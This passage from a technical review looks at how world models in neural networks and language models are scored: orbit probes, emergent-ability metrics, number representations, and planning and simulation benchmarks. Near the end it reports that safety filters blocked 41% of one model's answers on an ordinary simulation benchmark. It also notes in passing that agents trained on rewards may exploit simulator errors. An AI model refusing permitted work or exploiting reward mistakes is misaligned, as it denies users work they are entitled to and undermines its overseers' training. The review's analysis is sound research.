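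A network can predict trajectories well and forces badly because the trajectory score tests only one function of the state. Any internal calculation that gives the right next position gets a perfect score, including one that fits an ellipse and never computes a force. The researchers conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics. In Othello, they found that fine-tuned networks were more likely to confuse two boards that allow the same next moves than two that do not.

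Their own transfer results complicate this conclusion for Othello. On the two inductive bias scores, a transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71 for agreement on the same board, and 0.62 against 0.84 for telling boards apart). Yet after fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the untrained one. The inductive bias test assigns an arbitrary 0 or 1 to every board, and a network may have a usable representation of the board without generalising well from labels unrelated to the discs.

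### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin and must learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the original network, the best linear estimate of a bin's coordinate had an R² of about 0.86.

That is close to the 0.88 that counted as a success for Llama-2-7B's world map, but Liu and colleagues call it far from satisfactory. The bins are evenly spaced from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so this score means a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. They argue that nobody can compute an inverse-square force from such a map. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured only the network's input layer, and later layers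 evidently handle positions well enough to predict orbits very precisely.

Fewer bins gave better maps. In a simpler test on sine waves with *D* training symbols and *V* bins, they found

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

so halving the number of bins cut the unexplained variation by about 60%. They also tried feeding in the coordinates directly. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the network robust to its own errors, and it then predicted orbits better than networks with bins did.

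Even so, the force did not appear clearly until they limited how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Most probing studies would count an R² of 0.9 as strong evidence, and by that standard each network would contain both models. The unexplained share, 1 − R², separates the networks better, since it is about 100 times smaller for the force in the Newtonian network. Some correlation with the force is unavoidable, because on a circular orbit each component of the force is an exact multiple of the planet's corresponding coordinate. A probe that reads only position would therefore predict the force well.

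Physics explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

$$\vec{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_{i-1} + \Delta t^2\, \vec{a}_i$$

where $\vec{a}_i$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has little left to learn except the acceleration. The restriction therefore comes close to building the answer in. The test was also narrower than the original. Every orbit had the same central mass, and the evidence came from linear probes, without fine-tuning on new tasks, so it does not show that the Newtonian network would pass the inductive bias probe.

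The Keplerian network, which had the longer context, predicted orbits more accurately because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by trajectory error would therefore pick it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better on motions unlike any in its training data, where an ellipse might not fit.

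## Arithmetic answers scored by digit, by distance and all or nothing

An arithmetic answer, like a coordinate, can be scored by its distance from the correct value. Because a language model writes its answer as a string of symbols, the answer can also be scored by how many digits are right. If the correct answer is 833, then 832 is off by 1 and 633 is off by 200, but both have two of the three digits right. The choice between such measures and exact match became central to a dispute about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly.

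### Jumps that depend on the score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models. Multi-digit arithmetic was a prominent example. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps in ability between small and large models result from how answers are scored.

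If a model gets each of an answer's *L* symbols right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, as in the estimate for the seven beakers, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L \qquad \text{edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

Edit distance is the fewest symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Schaeffer and colleagues count it in tokens, the words or word fragments a model splits text into. The table applies the two formulas to five imaginary models that write five-digit sums.

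| Model | Digits right | Wrong digits per sum | Sums fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4.25 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 35% | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 55% | 2.25 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.25 | 23.7% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 77.4% |

Each model's digit accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than the previous model's. Exact-match accuracy rises by 5 points over the first two steps and by 72 over the last two. On a test of 100 sums, the first two models would probably score 0 or 1 and seem unable to add. Model 1 is right about eight times as often as random guessing, but a tester would need about 130,000 sums, on average, to see it give ten correct answers.

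Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, while token edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. However, a curve through only four model sizes can easily miss a jump between them.

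Multiple-choice questions produce jumps in a different way, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 49% to 51% on every question, its score goes from zero to full marks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps on such questions disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in image networks, for instance by giving credit for a set of handwritten characters only if the network classified every one correctly.

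Finally, they examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scores showed possible jumps. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that another researcher had labelled by hand. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores.

The count of five, which is part of the case that thresholds create apparent jumps, also depends on a threshold. It uses an "emergence score", which divides a model family's total gain by the typical gain from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the required score of 100 stringent. If accuracy rises from 0 to 80% across a family, the typical gain can be at most 0.8 percentage points to meet that requirement.

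### Jumps that survive other scores

The 2022 paper had already tried BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit to answers that resemble the reference text, and three of its tasks still showed jumps under these scores. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this evidence by showing that BLEU and a version of ROUGE can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only a little.

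Later replies used scores without this weakness. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, to test models throughout training. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value. So the Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA, did not remove these. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For most grammatical phenomena, the difference grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

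Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied five sizes of the Pythia language models, with ten copies of each size that started from different random parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different copies, and some copies of the small models never learned the task.

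Probability is not a neutral score either. If a model chooses between two tokens and the right one leads by *m* in the model's raw scores, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

When *m* rises steadily from −10 to 10, *p* stays below 1% for the first quarter of the way and above 99% for the last quarter, so most of its rise happens in between. But Baherwani and colleagues also found that the models changed internally at the time of the leap. Several attention heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, stopped spreading their attention evenly and focused on the relevant tokens. Copying the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint before the leap recovered most of the improvement.

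Although exact-match scoring can create apparent jumps, averaging over copies of a model can hide real ones. If each copy improves suddenly but at a different time, the average rises gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar explanation for smooth training loss, in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly but at different times.

That survey, from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues never denied that real jumps could occur. The survey leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. The two need not coincide. In small networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, accuracy on new sums stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply, although the circuit responsible grows gradually throughout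 the wait. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises researchers to replace exact match with a continuous score where they can and to look for internal measures that move before the visible jump.

A smooth curve also doesn't make a weak model useful. Model 4 in the table averages only 1.25 wrong digits per sum, but more than three quarters of its sums are wrong, too many for adding up invoices. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection for a task in which models unscramble words, where token edit distance correlated only weakly with exact match and hardly separated easy questions from hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on what people want from the answer. Someone forecasting the next model's performance may learn more from edit distance, if it tracks progress on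 the task, but exact match is more useful to someone who needs correct sums.

### Which answer is nearer to 1000?

Partial credit requires a definition of nearness, and numbers have at least two plausible ones. Suppose the true answer is 1000:

| Answer | Digits in the right place | Edit distance | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 of 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1001 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1900 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 900 |

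If the correct answer is 1000, 1900 scores much better than 999 by digits or edits, but its numerical error is 900 times larger. Digit scores also depend on notation. In binary, with each number padded to 11 digits, 999 matches 1000 in 7 places and 1900 matches it in 8, so the large difference between their digit scores almost disappears. Token edit distance depends on how a model splits text. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so for answers in this range a one-token error has a token edit distance of 1 whichever digits are wrong, and the score gives no more partial credit than exact match.

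*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) reports exact match, relative error and a normalised edit similarity side by side. It notes that relative error favours the leading digits, and it considers edit similarity closer to human perception. Research on how people judge quantities points the other way. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, take from psychology the distance

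$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

which puts 999 at 0.001 from 1000 and 1900 at 0.47.

Marjieh and colleagues asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, the distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, which counts the digit changes needed to turn one number into the other, explained 21%, and the two measures together explained 73%. Judging numbers partly by their digits can cause mistakes. In one test, a model needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five digits, the rates were 47% and 0.4%.

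Numerical distance is clearly the right measure for a concentration, but scoring by digit may be more useful for finding out how a model went wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time and found that most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. A slip in the hundreds digit produces 100 times the numerical error of the same slip in the units digit.

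### Half the digits of a product

Scoring each digit separately can also show where a model fails. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% of the products right. A network with 12 layers did no better. But the small network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the eight-digit product, and later learned the third from the end. It never learned the middle four. If it guessed those at random, its average score by digit would be about 55%, which could be mistaken for middling accuracy on every digit.

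The middle digits are hard because they combine many partial products. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be digits of the two factors and $r_{k-1}$ the carry from the previous column. The total for column *k* is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

Each digit of the product is the remainder when its column total is divided by 10, and the quotient is carried to the next column. Bai and colleagues trained a second network with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed, and it got every product right. Linear probes read the column totals much more accurately from this network than from the first. When they trained a network to predict these totals as an extra task, it learned to multiply without any written steps.

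Bai and colleagues attribute transformers' failure at multiplication to the difficulty of connecting digits far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this, because long multiplication on paper needs only two digits and a carry at each step. With a suitable layout, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update from their neighbours) with 321 parameters multiplied perfectly, even at 683 times its training length. Transformers still failed with the same layout.

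### Numbers on circles

A correct product does not show that a model represents anything about numbers beyond the answer. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues therefore studied language models' internal representations rather than their answers. For operations such as addition and multiplication, they looked for representations of the geometry of the space the numbers come from, properties such as divisibility, and the algebraic rules the operation obeys. The models stored a good deal of information about divisibility, and the researchers could sometimes reconstruct a patch of the plane from the activations, but such representations tended to be local and fragile.

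Levy and Geva looked for the digits themselves. Their probes map a digit *t* in base *b* to a point on a circle,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right)$$

so that 9 is next to 0. On held-out numbers up to 2000, probes in base 10 got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Most other bases stayed below 20%, and a single circle for the whole value gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

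That last failure is partly due to the scoring. Ten digits spaced around a circle are 36 degrees apart, while 2,000 values are 0.18 degrees apart. A probe that was always within 5 degrees would get every digit right but would rarely get the exact value, even though its estimate would be off by at most about 28. Levy and Geva note that the outputs of earlier linear probes correlated highly with a number's value but were rarely exact. The evidence that models represent numbers as base-10 digits is good, but it does not rule out that they also represent approximate magnitude.

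They also turned a digit's representation halfway round its circle, which should shift the digit by 5, changing 375 to 325, for example. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a linear direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. If only exact matches counted, the digit circles would seem to have almost no effect on the output.

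Better probes have since recovered whole values. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from sine waves and read numbers almost perfectly from the models' input vectors. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can give the last digit, and longer waves can narrow down the rest.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the same dominant wavelengths in models from three families. They also showed how much the result depends on the probe. When a long number spanned several tokens, their probe recovered the preceding part from the last token's activations 99% of the time. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, recovered it about half the time at best, so relying on it would have suggested that most of this information was missing.

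### Right answers behind wrong ones

Several of these probes recover the correct result when the model writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and chose the test set so that about half of the model's answers were wrong. Probes on the late layers predicted the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time. Even if they were right on every sum the model got right, they must also have been right on at least 80% of the sums it got wrong. A circular probe worked, but an ordinary linear probe that treated the digit as a quantity failed.

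A probe might do the addition itself, since the activations also contain the two numbers being added. Adding the two hundreds digits gives the right answer about half the time, whenever there is no carry. Sun and colleagues tested this and found that probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could read the result well only in much later layers. They conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, a more cautious claim than that the model knows the answer.

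Štefánik and colleagues found that when the model's written answer was wrong, a probe on at least one layer still recovered the right result for 94.4% of divisions, 56.8% of subtractions and 26.3% of multiplications. This test is lenient because a tester who doesn't know the answer can't tell which layer to trust. Quotients also tend to be small, so a probe is more likely to guess them on at least one layer.

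The researchers then pushed the activations towards the pattern for the correct result, which fixed up to 42% of wrong divisions and 30% of wrong multiplications. Because they had to supply the correct result, these fixes show that the model can use such a pattern but don't show that it had already worked out the answer.

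## World models written out as states, plans and programs

A language model can also write out an entire world model as a program or a list of rules. A tester can then read it without a probe, so there is no risk that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the answer. But two correct descriptions of the same world may differ in their names, number of states and rules, so the tester has to decide when two descriptions are equivalent and how to grade those that are not.

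### A turnstile written five ways

A turnstile stays locked until someone inserts a coin. The next push lets one person through and locks it again, and extra coins do nothing. Its world model has two states, two actions and four transitions:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| locked | coin | unlocked |
| locked | push | locked |
| unlocked | coin | unlocked |
| unlocked | push | locked |

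Suppose five language models try to write this down, and a tester scores each attempt in five ways. One attempt is missing a bracket, and its three middle scores assume that the tester adds it.

| Attempt | Same text | Same after renaming | F1 of transitions | Pushes predicted correctly | F1 behind a validity gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the states "shut" and "open" | no | yes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
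| Has separate unlocked states for one coin and for several | no | no | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Never locks again after the first coin | no | no | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Has a single state in which no push works | no | no | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Correct, but lacks a closing bracket | no | yes | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

The most literal form of exact match compares the text. It fails all five attempts, including the first, which differs from the reference only in the names it uses. An equivalence test instead checks whether a one-to-one renaming can turn the attempt into the reference. The first attempt passes this test because replacing "shut" with "locked" and "open" with "unlocked" makes it identical to the reference.

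A score is permutation-invariant if renaming or reordering the parts of an attempt never changes it. The usual method is to try the possible renamings and keep the best score. Two states allow only two renamings, but ten allow 3.6 million, so practical tests need shortcuts. A test that ignores names would also pass an attempt that misleads readers by swapping the turnstile's two state names throughout, calling it "locked" whenever a push would open it.

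F1 gives partial credit. If *A* is the set of transitions in the attempt and *B* the set in the reference, after the best renaming, then precision *P* is the share of *A* that is also in *B*, recall *R* is the share of *B* that is also in *A*, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

F1 always ranks two attempts at the same model in the same order as the Jaccard index does. The attempt with two unlocked states describes a turnstile that works perfectly, but at most three of its six transitions match the reference. Its precision is 3/6, its recall 3/4 and its F1 0.60. The attempt that never locks again describes a turnstile that gives free rides, yet it scores higher, at 0.75, because three of its four transitions are right.

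The next column shows how well each attempt predicts consequences. The score is the share of pushes for which the attempt correctly predicts whether someone gets through, in a long random sequence where coins and pushes are equally likely. The attempt with two unlocked states now scores 100%, but the one with a single state scores 50%, because half of all pushes follow another push and really do fail.

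The last column shows the F1 score after a validity gate, which gives zero to anything that does not run and leaves other scores unchanged. A missing bracket therefore lowers the score more than a turnstile that never opens.

### Equivalent planning problems

Researchers have worked out equivalence tests in most detail for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A domain file lists the actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and effects (facts that it changes). A problem file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that hold at the start.

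*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to turn descriptions of planning tasks into problem files. A parser accepted 96.1% of GPT-4o's files and a planning program could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. A file with the wrong goal is usually still solvable, so scoring by solvability mostly rewards a model for writing a valid problem, even if it is not the one described.

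Their test counts two problems as equivalent if a single renaming makes the starting states, goal states and actions all match. Suppose that block *a* starts on *b*, that *b* and *c* are on the table, and that the goal is to have *b* on *c*. A model writes that *x* starts on *y*, that *y* and *z* are on the table, and that the goal is *y* on *z*. Replacing *a*, *b* and *c* with *x*, *y* and *z* makes the two problems identical. If the model had written *z* on *y* as the goal, the starts would still match, and the goals would match on their own, since each puts one block on another. But no single renaming would match both, so the test would correctly reject the file. When a description asks only for a tower of three blocks, any blocks will do, so Zuo and colleagues match starts and goals separately.

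Two correct versions of a goal can differ in the facts they state as well as in the names they use. With three blocks, the goal "*a* on *b* and *b* on *c*" implies that *c* is on the table, and some files state this while others leave it out. The algorithm therefore first adds every fact that must hold whenever the goal is met. Zuo and colleagues implemented this step efficiently for three kinds of planning task, and each further kind needs its own code.

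Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, compared this test with a simpler one that allows only renaming. In one run of 60 problems with GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7% of the files passed the fuller test and 20.0% passed the simpler one. About four correct files therefore failed the simpler test because they stated the task differently. On tasks with durations, quantities and something to minimise or maximise, where only the simpler test was available, at most 6.7% of files passed. Rosa and colleagues warn that a file that fails to match differs from the reference but is not necessarily wrong.

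### Games with too many states

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, gave five language models situations that are more open to interpretation than planning problems, which tend to have one intended reading. The language models had to write each situation as a partially observable stochastic game, which lists the players, the states, each player's actions, the probabilities of moving between states and what each player sees. The researchers analysed 410 first attempts, written either as programs or as structured lists. They checked in three stages whether each game runs and is consistent, whether its structure matches a reference, and whether it captures the situation.

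Nine of the situations were simple games with known rules, for which the researchers had written references. Each language model wrote each game three times, which gave 135 attempts. Of these, 134 passed the first stage, and 28 of those matched the reference exactly. To compute F1, the researchers compared each attempt with its reference over the first three moves, aligning players, states and actions so that names and order did not matter. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median was 0.178.

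The exact matches cause the gap between the mean and the median. They contribute 28 points to a total of about 49, while the other 106 valid games average only about 0.20. The mean F1 therefore depends more on how many games matched exactly than on how close the others came.

Djaffal and colleagues also scored the same games with a second comparison, which treats each game as an unordered collection of features:

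| Language model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches | F1, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.556 | 0.488 | 0.498 | 8 of 27 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.531 | 0.453 | 0.472 | 9 of 27 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.432 | 0.415 | 0.409 | 6 of 27 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 4 of 27 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.313 | 0.142 | 0.171 | 1 of 27 | 0.52 |

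Coverage, their word for recall, exceeds precision for every language model, so they conclude that the models mostly add structure rather than miss it. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case. For one game with two permitted bids, it wrote a version with four bids and 101 states, although the description ruled out inventing bids. For the other models, the first comparison supports the conclusion only weakly, because they also miss about half of the reference or more. The second supports it better, with coverage between 0.78 and 0.94.

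Average F1 for the same games roughly doubles under the second comparison, and Qwen moves from third place to first. For the ninth game, the average rises from 0.127 to 0.82. Two games can have nearly the same features but connect them differently, so the second comparison can score an incorrectly connected game too high. The first scores a game too low when it splits a state in two, as with the turnstile.

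Djaffal and colleagues found a sign of such harshness in ten small world models that people had written by hand. All ten passed the other checks, but three had an F1 of only 0.68 to 0.78. (The researchers explain that these three branch more finely than their references. That ought to lower precision, but their table shows high precision and low coverage.)

They suggest that much of the disagreement arises because a situation can reasonably be formalised in several ways. Average F1 varied more between games than between language models, and when five models all depart from the same reference, that reference may be only one of several options. The results of repeated attempts also fit this explanation. In 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, all three attempts had the same structure, but that structure matched the reference in only four. In the other eleven, the model may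 have used a reasonable alternative each time or repeated the same mistake, and the invented bids show that some departures are plain errors.

The third stage, an automatic checklist of required and forbidden elements, did little to separate errors from reasonable alternatives. It passed all 135 games, including the one with invented bids. Djaffal and colleagues had not yet compared the checklist with human judgment, and they treat its results as preliminary.

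On nine other situations, which were open-ended and involved matters such as scarce resources, four of the five language models made the opposite kind of error. They left out structure that the reference contained, with precision between 0.77 and 0.86 and coverage between 0.21 and 0.38. Only Claude Opus 5 again added more than it missed. Neither an F1 score nor exact match can distinguish the two kinds of error. The difference matters to someone who uses the model to check whether an action is reversible, because a missing outcome can hide a danger and an invented one can raise a false alarm.

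### Gates and consequences

Nearly every game ran, so a validity gate would barely have changed the game results. Gates matter more when many attempts fail. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had language models write PDDL domain files, and computed F1 for predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects only if the file passed a validator. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on preconditions and effects when it could not correct its files.

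Scoring only the files that pass a validity gate can make an improving model look worse. GPT-4o mini produced valid files for 48.5% of the domains at first and for 72.3% after up to three corrections. Suppose the initially valid files average an F1 of 0.6 and the newly valid ones, which probably describe harder domains, average 0.4. The average over valid files then falls from 0.60 to 0.53. If invalid files count as zero, the average rises from 0.29 to 0.39. A gated score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how many attempts passed the gate and how the rest were counted.

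The result also depends on how much the tester repairs a world model before applying the pass-fail check. In another part of the study by Djaffal and colleagues, none of the 28 world models that Llama wrote for culturally sensitive situations passed a strict parser. After the researchers cleaned up stray formatting and brackets, 19 passed the validity check.

Some gates are also meant to test meaning. Rosa and colleagues accepted a file only if it parsed, led to a valid plan and passed a language model's comparison with the description. When people checked 24 of these comparisons, they agreed with the language model on 13. In one set of tasks, 18.3% of the final files matched the reference but failed the gate. The researchers sent rejected files back for repair, and the share that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. Apparently, the gate's rejections led the model to change files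 that were already right.

Another way to avoid depending on a reference text is to compare what two world models predict. Work on learning the rules of actions has long scored models by their overlap with a reference, but *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) warns that a good model may score low if it just reformulates the reference. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) gives the example of an unnecessary precondition, which lowers precision even when it never prevents an action. If a robot arm can lift a block only when the arm is empty, adding the precondition "the arm is not holding block *b*" doesn't affect when it can lift one.

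*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) therefore tries each action in the recorded states under both the learned rules and the true ones. It computes precision and recall for the allowed actions, much as Harang and colleagues did for legal chess moves. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) also scores effects. It counts only correctly predicted changes as successes, so a model earns no credit for predicting that everything stays the same, a prediction that would have scored well on the beakers.

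These scores can still be good when the learner has learned little. A learner that allows an action only when it is certain has perfect precision, even if it hardly ever allows anything. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* assigns a precision of 1 and a numerical error of 0 to an action the learner never learned, so only the recall of 0 shows the failure. The scores also depend on which states the tester tries. A rule that fails only in rare states will look perfect on ordinary recordings, as the chess networks did before anyone searched for their errors.

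Because the descriptions in *PDDLCoder* (2026) allow several valid encodings, the paper tests only whether the resulting plans work when a program executes them in the real environment. This is a much better test than checking whether a file is solvable under its own rules. But a world model can still pass if it includes only one of the possible routes to the goal, since a working plan needs only one.

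### One wrong balance among ninety fields

A language model can also act as a simulator, writing the next state without writing the rules. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 1,632 tasks from program code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each task gives the model a history of actions and responses and one final action, and asks for the environment's next response. The reference answer is the response the environment actually gave when the researchers executed that action.

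Each task in the GlobeBench benchmark has a scoring contract that lists harmless differences in presentation to ignore, such as the order of named fields. Numbers must agree exactly or within a stated tolerance, and an error message must name the right kind of error and the right object. A program first scores the clear cases, then a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges the rest, such as a game outcome in different words. Terra agreed with provisional reference judgments on 79.2% of 130 borderline answers.

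Despite this flexibility, the main score is pass or fail for the whole response. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the tasks, Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%, and all 20 models failed the same 631 tasks. Saban and colleagues chose a binary score because an answer may look right and still contain wrong numbers. They want simulators for training software agents, and an agent that learns from rewards may exploit any mistake in its simulated world.

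In one audit, GPT-5.5's answer failed because it gave a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also put the total off by one. The other 88 fields were right. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of fields right would pass only about 40% of answers with 90 fields. On 51 audits of this kind, four of the models that scored below Astra got between 74% and 93% of the balances right. Astra passed all 51 audits, and Grok passed 29.

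Partial credit by field would have its own problems, because one error can make several fields wrong. In another audit, a request is allowed only if its sponsors have enough votes and the resource is in the expected state. The votes and the state both depend on a number called the resource's capability, which takes 49 values over a history of 720 turns and never appears in the responses. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 when the right value was 89. Its reasoning from there was correct, but the wrong starting value led to the wrong votes, the wrong state and a wrong refusal.

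Six of the 12 main fields in Grok's answer to this request are right. All six right values appear in the request, so a model could get half marks by copying them. The six wrong fields all follow from one mistake, which a score by field would count six times. That score would understate how well Grok applied the rules and give credit for fields that required no world model. A fairer partial score would leave out the copied fields and check the capability separately from what follows from it.

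The binary score also makes it harder to say why tasks are difficult. Average success was 43.49% when the final action changed nothing and 5.10% when it also changed things that it did not name. Long histories and long answers, rather than a failure to follow side effects, may explain much of the drop, since each additional value is another chance to fail. Of the 977 tasks in the second group, 945 are long audits that the researchers had labelled this way by design. On the 24 tasks where they measured such a change directly, success was 51.9%.

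Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.35%, but the provider's safety filters blocked 41% of its answers, and it passed 44.9% of the tasks it did answer. The lower figure is suitable for judging the model as a simulator for training agents, since a simulator that refuses is no use for that, but it is a poor measure of how well the model tracks states. The higher figure isn't comparable with other models' scores, because the blocked tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

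### Plans from networks that never state the rules

A plan shows less of a world model than a program does, because it contains one series of actions and none of the alternatives. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) therefore tested both the plans and the activations of the model that wrote them. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to write complete plans for stacking blocks and for moving packages by plane.

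The training plans were of three kinds: random walks, random walks that never return to an earlier state, and near-optimal plans from a planning program. Each complete test plan was cut off at a random step, and every possible next action was listed, valid or not. Linear probes on the activations predicted whether an action was valid and which facts would hold after it. A second test ranked the actions by the model's output probabilities and passed a plan only if every valid action ranked above every invalid one.

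Emami and colleagues scored the validity probes by F1 because over 90% of the listed actions were invalid. A probe that labelled every action invalid would be over 90% accurate, but its F1 for valid actions would be zero. The validity probes reached an F1 of about 1.0 in the middle and upper layers, whichever plans the model had trained on. In the ranking test, however, about 81% of plans passed after training on random walks, 29% after walks without repeats and 9% after near-optimal plans. These figures are averages over both kinds of task and over versions that did or did not write out intermediate states.

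Emami and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the models represent more than their outputs show. Part of the contrast comes from scoring the probe on individual actions rather than whole lists. A problem with four blocks has 32 possible actions. If three are valid and a probe independently gets each action right 99% of the time, its F1 is about 0.95, but it gets all 32 right only 72% of the time. The 81% for random walks is therefore compatible with a nearly perfect probe. Scoring the probe on whole lists as well would have made the comparison fair.

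That cannot explain a score of 9%, but the training data can. Like the taxi networks trained on shortest paths, a planner trained only on near-optimal plans gets no training signal to rank a valid but pointless action above an invalid one.

The probes for individual facts were less consistent. They identified perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which. Emami and colleagues point out that the labels for an empty arm are evenly balanced. With five blocks, however, at most 4 of the 20 possible facts of the form "*x* is on *y*" can be true at once, and F1 is lower for rarer facts even when the probe is equally accurate. A probe that is right 95% of the time on both true and false cases has an F1 of 0.95 if the fact is true half the time, and 0.66 if it is true 5% of the time. Some of the difference between facts may therefore come from the use of F1, and a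 baseline for each fact would help to show how much.

Emami and colleagues then gave the block-stacking models more blocks than they had trained on. These are the results for models that did not write out intermediate states:

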